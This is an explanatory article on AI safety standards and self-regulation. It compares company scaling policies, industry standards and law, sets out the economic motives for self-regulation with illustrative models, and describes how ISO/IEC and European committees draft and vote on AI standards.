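# Industry standard setting as self-regulation in AI safety

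## What a safety standard is, and how it differs from risk management and company scaling policies

In industry standard setting, companies and private organisations write down how a product should perform, how to test it, or how to run the process behind it. This is self-regulation when an industry writes the rules for itself and, in stronger forms, also monitors and enforces them. In AI safety, the rules mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The possible harms range from biased or unreliable output, which is familiar from other software, to catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

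Legislatures have begun to act on these risks, but companies and standards bodies still define much of what counts as safe practice, in documents that differ widely in authority. A company manages risk internally and may also publish a safety policy. An outside body may write a standard, and a law may apply to all of these. The four are easy to confuse because the same laboratory test can appear in each.

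### What makes a document a standard

A standard is a written specification for a product, test or process, meant for repeated use by many parties. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives a narrower formal definition in its entry *standard* (2013), which describes a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The wording comes from a guide that the IEC shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

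A company's private rulebook does not meet that definition because no recognised body approved it and other companies had no part in agreeing it. Companies still use the word for their own rules. Microsoft, for example, has a "Responsible AI Standard", which Schiff (2026) classifies as an internal company framework in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*.

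Standards also vary widely in detail, and none in AI safety is nearly as detailed as the US federal standard for children's car seats. That standard, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) cites, runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes.

AI standards can usefully be divided into four kinds. One is the vocabulary standard, which defines terms so that later documents can build on them. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

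A test-method standard sets out how to measure something but need not define an acceptable result. It may also cover sampling, statistics and the order of the tests, according to *Types of standards* by EVS, the Estonian standards body. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives two AI examples: ISO/IEC TS 4213, for measuring how well a machine-learning system classifies things, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, for assessing how well a neural network withstands inputs designed to fool it.

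Performance requirements, which add a pass mark, are rarer in AI. Schiff observes that international documents on robustness and bias often don't set precise numerical thresholds. China sets them in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, an assessor asks the service 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The assessor also asks 300 questions that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95%. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but a regulator can make it obligatory in practice by citing it. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete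 fiercely and replace their models quickly.

A management-system requirement concerns the organisation: who is responsible, which procedures exist, and how managers review them. ISO/IEC 42001 does this for AI.

Whether a rule covers procedures or results matters a great deal for safety claims. Without a required performance test, a company could fully satisfy a management-system standard and still release a model that would fail a sensible one. Schiff sees a trade-off between the two kinds of rule. Auditors can verify procedures fairly easily, but badly designed procedural rules turn into box-ticking. Rules about outcomes let companies find their own solutions, but they are harder to audit and easier to game. They are also harder to apply to something like weapons misuse, because the outcome that matters is a rare disaster and any test can only measure a stand-in for it.

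Conformity assessment, which is separate from writing a standard, means checking whether a product or organisation meets it. The firm or an outside body may carry out the check, and certification is an outside body's written statement that the product or organisation passed. Agarwal and Nene put standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification on four separate layers below the law, because any of them can be missing. For example, a fairness standard is little use to an auditor without an agreed way of measuring fairness.

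### Degrees of self-regulation

The weakest form of self-regulation is a promise by a single firm. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a promise does not bind competitors, and the firm can end it. Amodei does not treat voluntary action as enough. His essay of that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation and describes the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

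Shared practice comes next, where several companies agree to do roughly the same thing without going through a standards body. They may do this through industry forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, or through joint public pledges. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The companies all made the same pledge, but each wrote its own protocol.

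A formal standard gives companies a common text. A standards body such as ISO, the IEC or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) circulates a draft for comment and then puts it to a vote. These bodies are mostly private non-profits that convene industry members and other interested parties, so the process remains largely industry-led. They do not normally punish companies that ignore a standard.

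The strongest form of self-regulation is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms, often under government supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for brokerage firms, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A September 2026 plan would create a similar authority for AI.

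Arrangements along this scale differ in how many parties have to agree before a rule can change, and in whether anyone other than the firm can penalize it for breaking the rule. They don't necessarily differ in strictness, since an SRO can enforce weak rules and a single firm can commit to demanding ones. Governments can get involved at almost any point by consulting with a standards body, overseeing its process or citing its standards in regulation. At the far end, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, a government can write its own "standards" and make them binding, at which point standards and regulation differ mostly in name.

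### Five questions that separate the instruments

Risk management is an organisation's process for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks. A frontier safety policy is one company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each capability level triggers. Anthropic calls its own a "responsible scaling policy", and people sometimes call all such policies "scaling policies". The table compares both with an industry standard and a law.

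| | Risk management | Frontier safety policy | Industry standard | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The organisation, often from published guidance | One company | A standards body, by drafting, comment and vote | A legislature, with regulators adding detail |
| Whom does it cover? | That organisation | That company | Whoever adopts it, or has to under a law or contract | Everyone within its legal scope |
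| Who may change it? | Management | The company, by its own procedure | The standards body, by its published procedure | The legislature or an authorised regulator |
| Who checks it? | Internal staff, sometimes an auditor | Company staff, and reviewers the company selects | The adopter itself or an outside certifier | Regulators and courts |
| What follows from a breach? | Internal correction | Criticism, internal investigation, perhaps a revised policy | Loss of a certificate or a customer | Penalties, orders or liability |

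The entries for frontier safety policies are the most open to dispute, because some companies have built real procedures around them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, but not whether the outcomes were safe. Anthropic chooses external reviewers for its published risk assessments with the Trust's approval, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in the company.

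These checks provide more scrutiny than a promise alone would, but Anthropic added all of them itself and can remove them.

A company that breaches its own scaling policy can respond by changing the policy, which it could not do with a legal deadline. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 one round finished three days late. The company disclosed the lapse, judged that it posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months in the next version, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It said the short interval had led to rushed and poorer testing, which is plausible.

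Any serious consequences attached to industry standards have to come from other institutions. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) lists treaties, national mandates, government purchasing requirements and market incentives among the things that spread nominally voluntary standards. But Cihon thinks market forces alone would not get companies to adopt standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from customers.

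### One test, four settings

Before releasing a new model, a company can test in several ways whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Anthropic also tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark.

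In the firm's risk management, the results inform a judgement, and no particular score decides the outcome in advance. Staff combine the results with what they know about attackers and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and give that estimate to whoever makes the decision. In the process Anthropic describes for its risk reports, internal experts draft the assessment, colleagues look for gaps, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, including whether the benefits justify the risks.

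In a frontier safety policy, the same results trigger commitments by the company. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models that cross this threshold, the company commits to maintaining classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who get exemptions, continual testing for ways around the safeguards, and security controls. OpenAI's policy has a comparable level called "High", and the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

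Excerpts compiled by METR show that the thresholds sound alike but set different tests. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The better the tools in the comparison, the smaller the uplift a new model will show. Microsoft grades models at four levels according to the skill of the person helped and whether the weapon is known or novel. Because of these differences, one company could place a model above its threshold while another, with identical data, placed it below.

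A common test method would remove much of this disagreement. It would have to specify who the participants are, what they may use for comparison, which tasks they attempt, how to score them, and how hard the testers must try to draw out what the model can do. Too little effort can make a model look weaker than it is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. With an agreed method, an outside laboratory could repeat the test and get a comparable number. Someone would still have to add a performance requirement to set how high a number is too high.

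California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, now requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The passage prescribes no biological test or score, so the company still sets its own thresholds. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act, is a little more specific about form. Its signatories commit to defining risk tiers by what a model can do, making the tiers measurable, and including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

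### Where the lines blur

California's law already blurs one of the distinctions in the table, because it gives legal force to a document that the company writes for itself. The best-known overlap, between standards and risk management, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after several open calls for comment. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's responsibilities, policies and culture. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers assessing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers ranking them and acting on them. The framework also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable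 and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST wrote the framework to suit any AI technology in any use, so its guidance is general. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that it names no specific evaluations, which would need more context, and that NIST has encouraged "profiles" with more concrete guidance. A company worried about biological weapons would use the framework to map, measure and manage the risk of misuse, but would have to find a specific test elsewhere. Although the framework's content is advice about risk management, it works like a standard in practice because many organisations can work from the same text and legislators can cite it. Schiff classes it as an organisational process standard, alongside ISO/IEC 42001, but warns that the boundaries between such categories are blurry.

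ISO/IEC 23894 is a clearer example of the same overlap. It is a formal international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risks, so a company that follows it is doing risk management according to a standard. Because it sets no requirements, auditors cannot certify companies against it.

Company policies also become more like standards when competitors copy them. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that year, on September 19. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with such policies, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development. Anthropic has said it meant to offer an example others might draw on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, goes further, describing these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act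 and the EU AI Act. Copying turns a policy into shared practice, but it does not produce a common text, and each company can still change its own version alone.

Anthropic's record shows how much one company can change its scaling policy. The first version, by GovAI's account, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

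Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It keeps a narrower commitment to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor with a highly capable model, or if there is strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can themselves show that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but it does not commit to doing so.

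The argument about competitors may be sound, but the company's leadership proposed the change and its board approved it without a vote from anyone outside, including the rivals that had modelled policies on the original. A standards body would have had to put a change of that size out for comment and ballot.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by the summer. On May 26, 2026, it changed its higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it was worried about. The July 8 revision, version 3.4, was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). It loosened one rule by requiring the company to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff holding regular clearance. It tightened another by requiring the company to disclose when it has redacted something from the public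 version.

Being able to move this fast can be an advantage. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and Schiff counts slow consensus-building among the main problems with formal AI standards. But Anthropic also concedes that different actors may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. It suggests that, in the shorter term, standards-setting organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary means.

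## Why companies write rules for themselves before the law does

A company that adopts a safety standard early pays for something no law yet requires. Sincere concern explains some of this, but economists have mostly looked for reasons a firm interested only in profit would do it, and they have found several. Different reasons lead to different standards. A firm that hopes to keep legislators away needs a rule that satisfies them, which may not be the rule it would choose if it wanted to burden rivals who would struggle to comply.

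### Heading off legislation

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives an influential account of how firms pre-empt laws by regulating themselves. It treats politics as a market that consumers enter by organising and lobbying for a law. Firms can keep them out by voluntarily cutting pollution far enough that the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth the effort of lobbying for it.

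Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their toxic chemical releases when the threat of regulation rose. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, a loose proxy because places with many conservationists may also pressure firms in other ways. Even if a law looks certain, firms may hope to soften it by writing rules that cost them less to follow and that legislators can copy.

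### A reputation that rivals share

Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they punish the whole industry for one firm's accident. King, Lenox and Barnett proposed this idea of a "reputation commons" in 2002, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tests it. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the industry's new self-regulatory body said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, 2008). In the chemical industry, the US government charged all producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish who had filled them.

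Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%. Once the industry had set up Responsible Care, a self-regulatory programme, the loss became negligible.

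Time since the Bhopal disaster added no significant explanatory power, which weakens the case that fading memories caused the last drop. After the programme began, an accident at a member firm did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members got no special protection from accidents elsewhere. Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving outsiders better information, and they cite earlier studies in which members cut pollution no faster than non-members. So an industry may be able to repair its shared reputation without becoming much safer. Barnett and King leave open whether price effects this small drove the firms to act, though they believe the fear of a larger accident played a part.

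*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to frontier AI, where one developer's carelessness could devastate the industry, so developers have a reason to want a common rule. But each also has a reason to break it, because a developer that spends less on safety keeps the savings while its competitors bear most of the damage. The paper therefore predicts that developers will take much less care than would be efficient.

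### Reassuring customers and burdening competitors

A standard can also help a careful firm stand out. Barnett and King use the economics of signalling to set out the conditions for this. Membership must cost careless firms more than they would gain by joining to look careful, and it must cost careful firms less than they gain. A credible party, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and customers must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Studies of ISO management standards, which mainly address buyers and suppliers, support the signalling account.

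AI companies' own pledges mostly fail because they lack an independent auditor. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI models while they are in use, rates several verification methods as blocked under pure self-regulation, because no independent party can make an assurance meaningful. It adds that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise those ratings. Customers would probably value even a good certificate more for reliability than for protection against bioweapons, since most of a bioweapon's victims would not be party to the sale.

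A less public-spirited motive is to raise competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that a dominant firm can gain from doing this even if its own costs rise too. When smaller rivals' costs rise, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike in a price war, it doesn't have to drive rivals out of business or lose money first. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

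Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives several cases. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, and a vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive advantage. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, planned to stop making the old ones ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought DuPont hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that had no substitutes. Both firms may still have improved the environment, so a self-interested motive doesn't make the resulting rule bad.

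The theory fits voluntary standards less well than mandatory ones, because rivals can ignore a voluntary standard until a customer, insurer or legislature requires it.

### Getting out of a race

Testing can delay a release, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how this competition erodes voluntary commitments by giving laboratories a market incentive to follow when one weakens its safety standards. Every developer might prefer that all be careful but still be unwilling to be careful alone. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it narrowed its commitment to pause in February 2026.

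A shared standard could slow such a race if developers could see their rivals following it. Cihon argues that a public commitment to a specific standard gives competitors partial information about an otherwise closed laboratory, without the dangers of publishing everything. He also wants standards to be enforced, but voluntary commitments so far have had little enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that they rely entirely on self-reporting, with no external verification.

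### The public-interest case

Firms may also be better placed than legislators to write the first rules. Developers see what a new model can do before anyone else and can rewrite a test within weeks. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, adds that the US Congress is slow and divided, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge federal agencies' rules. It expects industry self-regulation to become a main form of AI governance in the United States in the near term. King says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "firms can regulate where nations cannot" because they span the globe and some have more money than governments.

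The argument from expertise is strongest for test methods, where mistakes are technical, and weaker for deciding how much risk the public should bear. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that in the existing commitments, the laboratories both define the risks and choose the criteria for judging them. US officials and company executives negotiated the White House commitments of July 2023 without public deliberation or authority from Congress.

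### A worked example

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how pre-emption works and where it fails. Five firms face a law that has a 60% chance of passing and would cost each of them 100. A voluntary standard costs each adopter 20, whether or not the law passes. If at least four firms adopt it, the law's chance of passing falls to 20%. Each firm wants to minimize its expected cost, which depends on what the other four do.

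| Other firms that adopt | Expected cost of adopting | Expected cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 |

An outcome is stable if no firm can do better by changing its own decision while the others keep theirs. It is stable for no firm to adopt, because each firm expects to pay 60 and a lone adopter would pay 80. It is also stable for exactly four firms to adopt. Each adopter pays 40, but if one left, only three would remain, so the threat would return to 60% and the firm that left would pay 60. The fifth firm pays 20 and would pay 40 if it joined.

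No other number of adopters works. If all five companies adopt the rules, each pays 40, and any one of them could save 20 by leaving. If only one, two or three adopt them, each adopter pays 80 and would do better to drop out.

The fifth firm is a free rider, which Delmas and Keller (2005) define in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* as a firm that benefits from another's actions without sharing the costs. Its absence does not raise the industry's total cost, since the five firms together pay 180 with four adopters, 200 with five and 300 with none. The public has more reason than the industry to be concerned, because the firm that stays out may well be the careless one.

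Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reach a similar result for pollution. In their simplest example, two identical firms must together cut emissions from 20 units to 16 or face a tax. If both take part, each earns 96. If only one does, it makes the whole cut and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither does, each earns 64 after the tax. The stable outcome is one participant and one free rider. This still meets the target, but splitting the cut would be cheaper. With a stricter target of 12 units, it is also stable for neither firm to take part.

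Getting from no adopters to four is hard because no firm wants to go first. Firms could agree that the standard takes effect only once four have signed, but they would still have to settle which firm gets to be the fifth and stay out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that government could remove the option of staying out by requiring every frontier developer to carry insurance, ideally through a mutual insurer that sets safety rules for them all.

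Self-regulation of this kind depends on a credible threat of law. The fourth firm joins only if joining cuts the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points, because each point is worth 1 to it and the standard costs 20. If the law had only a 15% chance to begin with, even a standard certain to prevent it would not be worth adopting. If the standard cut the chance from 60% to 20%, firms would accept a cost of up to 40. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* finds the same dependence in a model with one polluter. In that model, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how far the firm cuts pollution depends on how likely legislation is.

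### Changing the assumptions

The model's boldest assumption is that a voluntary standard makes a law much less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested a similar claim in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. They told voters, activists and government officials about firms' voluntary environmental programmes, and fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined, which supports the model's participation threshold.

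*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) mostly failed to reproduce the effect in two experiments, which used real company campaigns and had more than 2,800 participants in total. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made no significant difference to support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts on bee-harming insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, but also that Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, and these two beliefs had opposite effects on their support for regulation. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of industry-wide action, they found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

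A 40-point fall in the chance of a law therefore looks too large to come from ordinary public opinion. It would have to come from officials, activists or lobbying, whose effects Kim and colleagues did not test.

Legislators might instead treat the standard as a draft law, so that adoption makes legislation more likely. Suppose four adopters raise the chance of a law from 60% to 80%. If the law still costs everyone 100, an adopter expects to pay 100 in total, 20 for the standard and 80 for the likely law, and nobody adopts. But if legislators copy the standard, adopters already comply and pay only their original 20. The firm that stays out expects to pay 16, because it faces an 80% chance of spending the same 20 later, so free riding saves only 4. Four adopters are stable again, and every firm pays less than it did under pre-emption.

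Firms risk having legislators copy the standard and then tighten it. Puller uses the term "ratchet effect" for this problem, in which firms that show they can comply at low cost invite a stricter rule and so have a reason to hold back. In the example, adoption is worthwhile only if the eventual law would cost adopters less than 50 on top of the cost of the standard.

The ratchet can appeal to a firm that wants to burden its rivals. Suppose one of the five firms has already built most of the safeguards. The law would cost it only 20 and bring it sales worth 40, 10 from each rival, leaving it 20 better off. It has no reason to help pre-empt the law, though it may adopt the standard to prove that compliance is possible. The other four can still reach the threshold without it, but now only if all of them take part. In Puller's model, this rivalry can offset the ratchet effect, and a regulator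 that stays free to tighten the rules may get more clean technology than one that commits in advance.

Competition for customers can also break up the four-firm agreement. Suppose each firm that stays out takes sales worth 5 from each adopter. An adopter now pays 45. If it left, it would pay 60 but win sales worth 15 from the three remaining adopters, for the same net cost of 45. If each outside firm took more than 5 from each adopter, firms would leave the agreement, and the only stable outcome would be for no firm to adopt. A standard that works in an industry with loyal customers could fail where AI developers compete closely.

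### A weaker standard now or a stronger law later

A standard that benefits the firms in this model may not benefit the public. Suppose, again for illustration, that the standard prevents 30 units of harm a year from the start, while the law would prevent 100 a year but could not take effect for three years. Over ten years, waiting for the law prevents an expected 420 units, because there is a 60% chance of seven years at 100 units a year. Adopting the standard cuts the chance of the law to 20% and prevents an expected 398 units, slightly fewer than waiting. If the law would take four years, adopting the standard prevents more harm than waiting, 384 units compared with 360.

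The total changes more with different assumptions about how the standard affects legislation. If the standard has no effect on the chance of legislation, as the experiments by Kim and colleagues would suggest, it is pure gain and the total rises to 594. If legislators copy the weak standard, which is the case in which the firms paid least, the total is only about 300.

Early protection is very valuable, even when it is weak, if the worst danger comes from the next few models, but losing the stronger law could be a serious mistake if the danger comes from much more capable systems some years away. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) expresses doubt that purely voluntary regulation can be a permanent solution, and suggests that private efforts may work best as a supplement to government enforcement.

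If a legislature tries to get both by welcoming the standard while still drafting the law, firms may expect the same law whatever they do. In the model, they would then gain nothing by adopting the standard, and they would need another reason to do so, such as their shared reputation or a customer's request.

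## How standards bodies write AI standards

Companies that want a common safety standard need a text they can all accept. The most formal way to get one is through a standards body, where volunteer experts, many of whom work for those companies, write drafts and countries vote on them.

ISO and the IEC jointly run the main international committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating and 26 observing countries, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. The committee's recent publications cover impact assessment, data quality, bias, explainability and the auditing of AI management systems.

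### From proposal to publication

SC 42 has worked under new procedures since October 5, 2026. ISO (2026) told its committees that this single set would replace the separate supplements for ISO, the IEC and their joint committee. The new procedures describe six stages from proposal to publication (ISO/IEC, 2026).

Suppose Britain wants an international standard for testing whether an AI model helps novices build a biological weapon. Its national standards body submits a new work item proposal with a justification, a project leader and, if possible, a first draft. The participating countries then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of the supporters must commit experts to the project. A vote against doesn't count unless the country gives a reason.

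A working group then prepares a working draft. Countries and partner organisations appoint its experts, but most experts take part in a personal capacity, not as official representatives. Once the experts agree on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft for at least eight weeks of written comments. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before the chair judges that the participating countries have reached consensus. The chair can skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree.

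The draft then goes to the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those that took no part in the committee. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, national bodies normally vote again, for six weeks, on a final draft whose technical content can no longer change. A draft that fails the enquiry can go back for revision, continue as a less formal document, or be dropped.

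On the normal timetable, the comment period and the three votes take a total of 38 weeks, excluding drafting. A project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to 12 months.

### How countries vote and what consensus means

Each country has one vote in SC 42, and companies have none. But each country's national body consults people in that country before deciding how to vote, and those people often include company employees. A multinational company can have staff on several national committees at once.

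Outside organisations can take part as "liaisons". ISO lists 25 that work with SC 42 at committee level, including the IEEE, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum is not among them. The main type of liaison can propose projects and appoint experts but cannot vote.

The rules define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned and whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. Objectors have a right to be heard and may appeal, but they have no veto. If the chair is unsure whether the countries agree on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle it.

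The chair has no vote but has a good deal of influence. SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, is American, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. Both must set aside their national position in these roles.

At the enquiry stage, approval depends on vote counts rather than a judgement of consensus. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The illustrative ballots below show how the two tests interact.

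| Participating members | Other national bodies | Two-thirds test | One-quarter test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 for, 9 against | No votes | 70% for: pass | 30% against: fail | Fails |
| 21 for, 7 against, 2 abstain | No votes | 75% for: pass | 25% against: pass | Passes |
| 21 for, 9 against | 10 for | 70% for: pass | 22.5% against: pass | Passes |
| 18 for, 12 against | 20 for | 60% for: fail | 24% against: pass | Fails |

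When only participating members vote, the one-quarter test is stricter than the two-thirds test because it requires 75% support. The draft in the 21–9 ballot has only 70%, so it fails. It would pass if two opponents abstained, or if ten countries that took no part in the committee also voted for it. The two-thirds test prevents those countries from passing a draft that too many participating members oppose.

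These rules protect a sizeable minority of countries, but they give much less protection to groups such as consumers or workers if other members outvote them on each country's national committee.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, published in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems.

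A company starts by deciding which activities its management system covers and whose needs it has to consider. Senior management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks against them, and chooses how to treat those that are too high. It must separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

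An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation, testing, incident reporting and suppliers. The company compares its measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", in which it explains which controls it has included or left out and why. It must then provide competent staff, carry out its plans, monitor the results, run internal audits and correct failures. Senior managers review the whole system at planned intervals.

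None of this sets how safe a model must be. One developer might require its model to refuse 99% of dangerous biology requests before release, while another accepts 60%. Both can document their criteria, run the tests, record the results and have managers review them, so both could meet ISO/IEC 42001, even though the second model would help with dangerous requests far more often. An auditor might find that the 60% criterion contradicts the company's own policy, but the standard doesn't set a minimum refusal rate.

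The standard can still improve safety indirectly. A company that must name someone responsible for testing, and keep records of it, is less likely to release an untested model by mistake. But even certification covers only the company's management system, not any particular model.

The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough to meet the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems have a quality management system. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited fundamental differences in what the two texts mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for an organisation usually means uncertainty about its own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A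 company could therefore manage risks to its own business well, such as losing customers, while neglecting harm to people who are not its customers.

### What the other bodies produce

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national bodies, write AI standards. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its most important task is to write harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to support an EU law. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025 to match the final AI Act. JTC 21's standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. They do not set capability thresholds for frontier models.

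JTC 21 works more closely with government than SC 42 does. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

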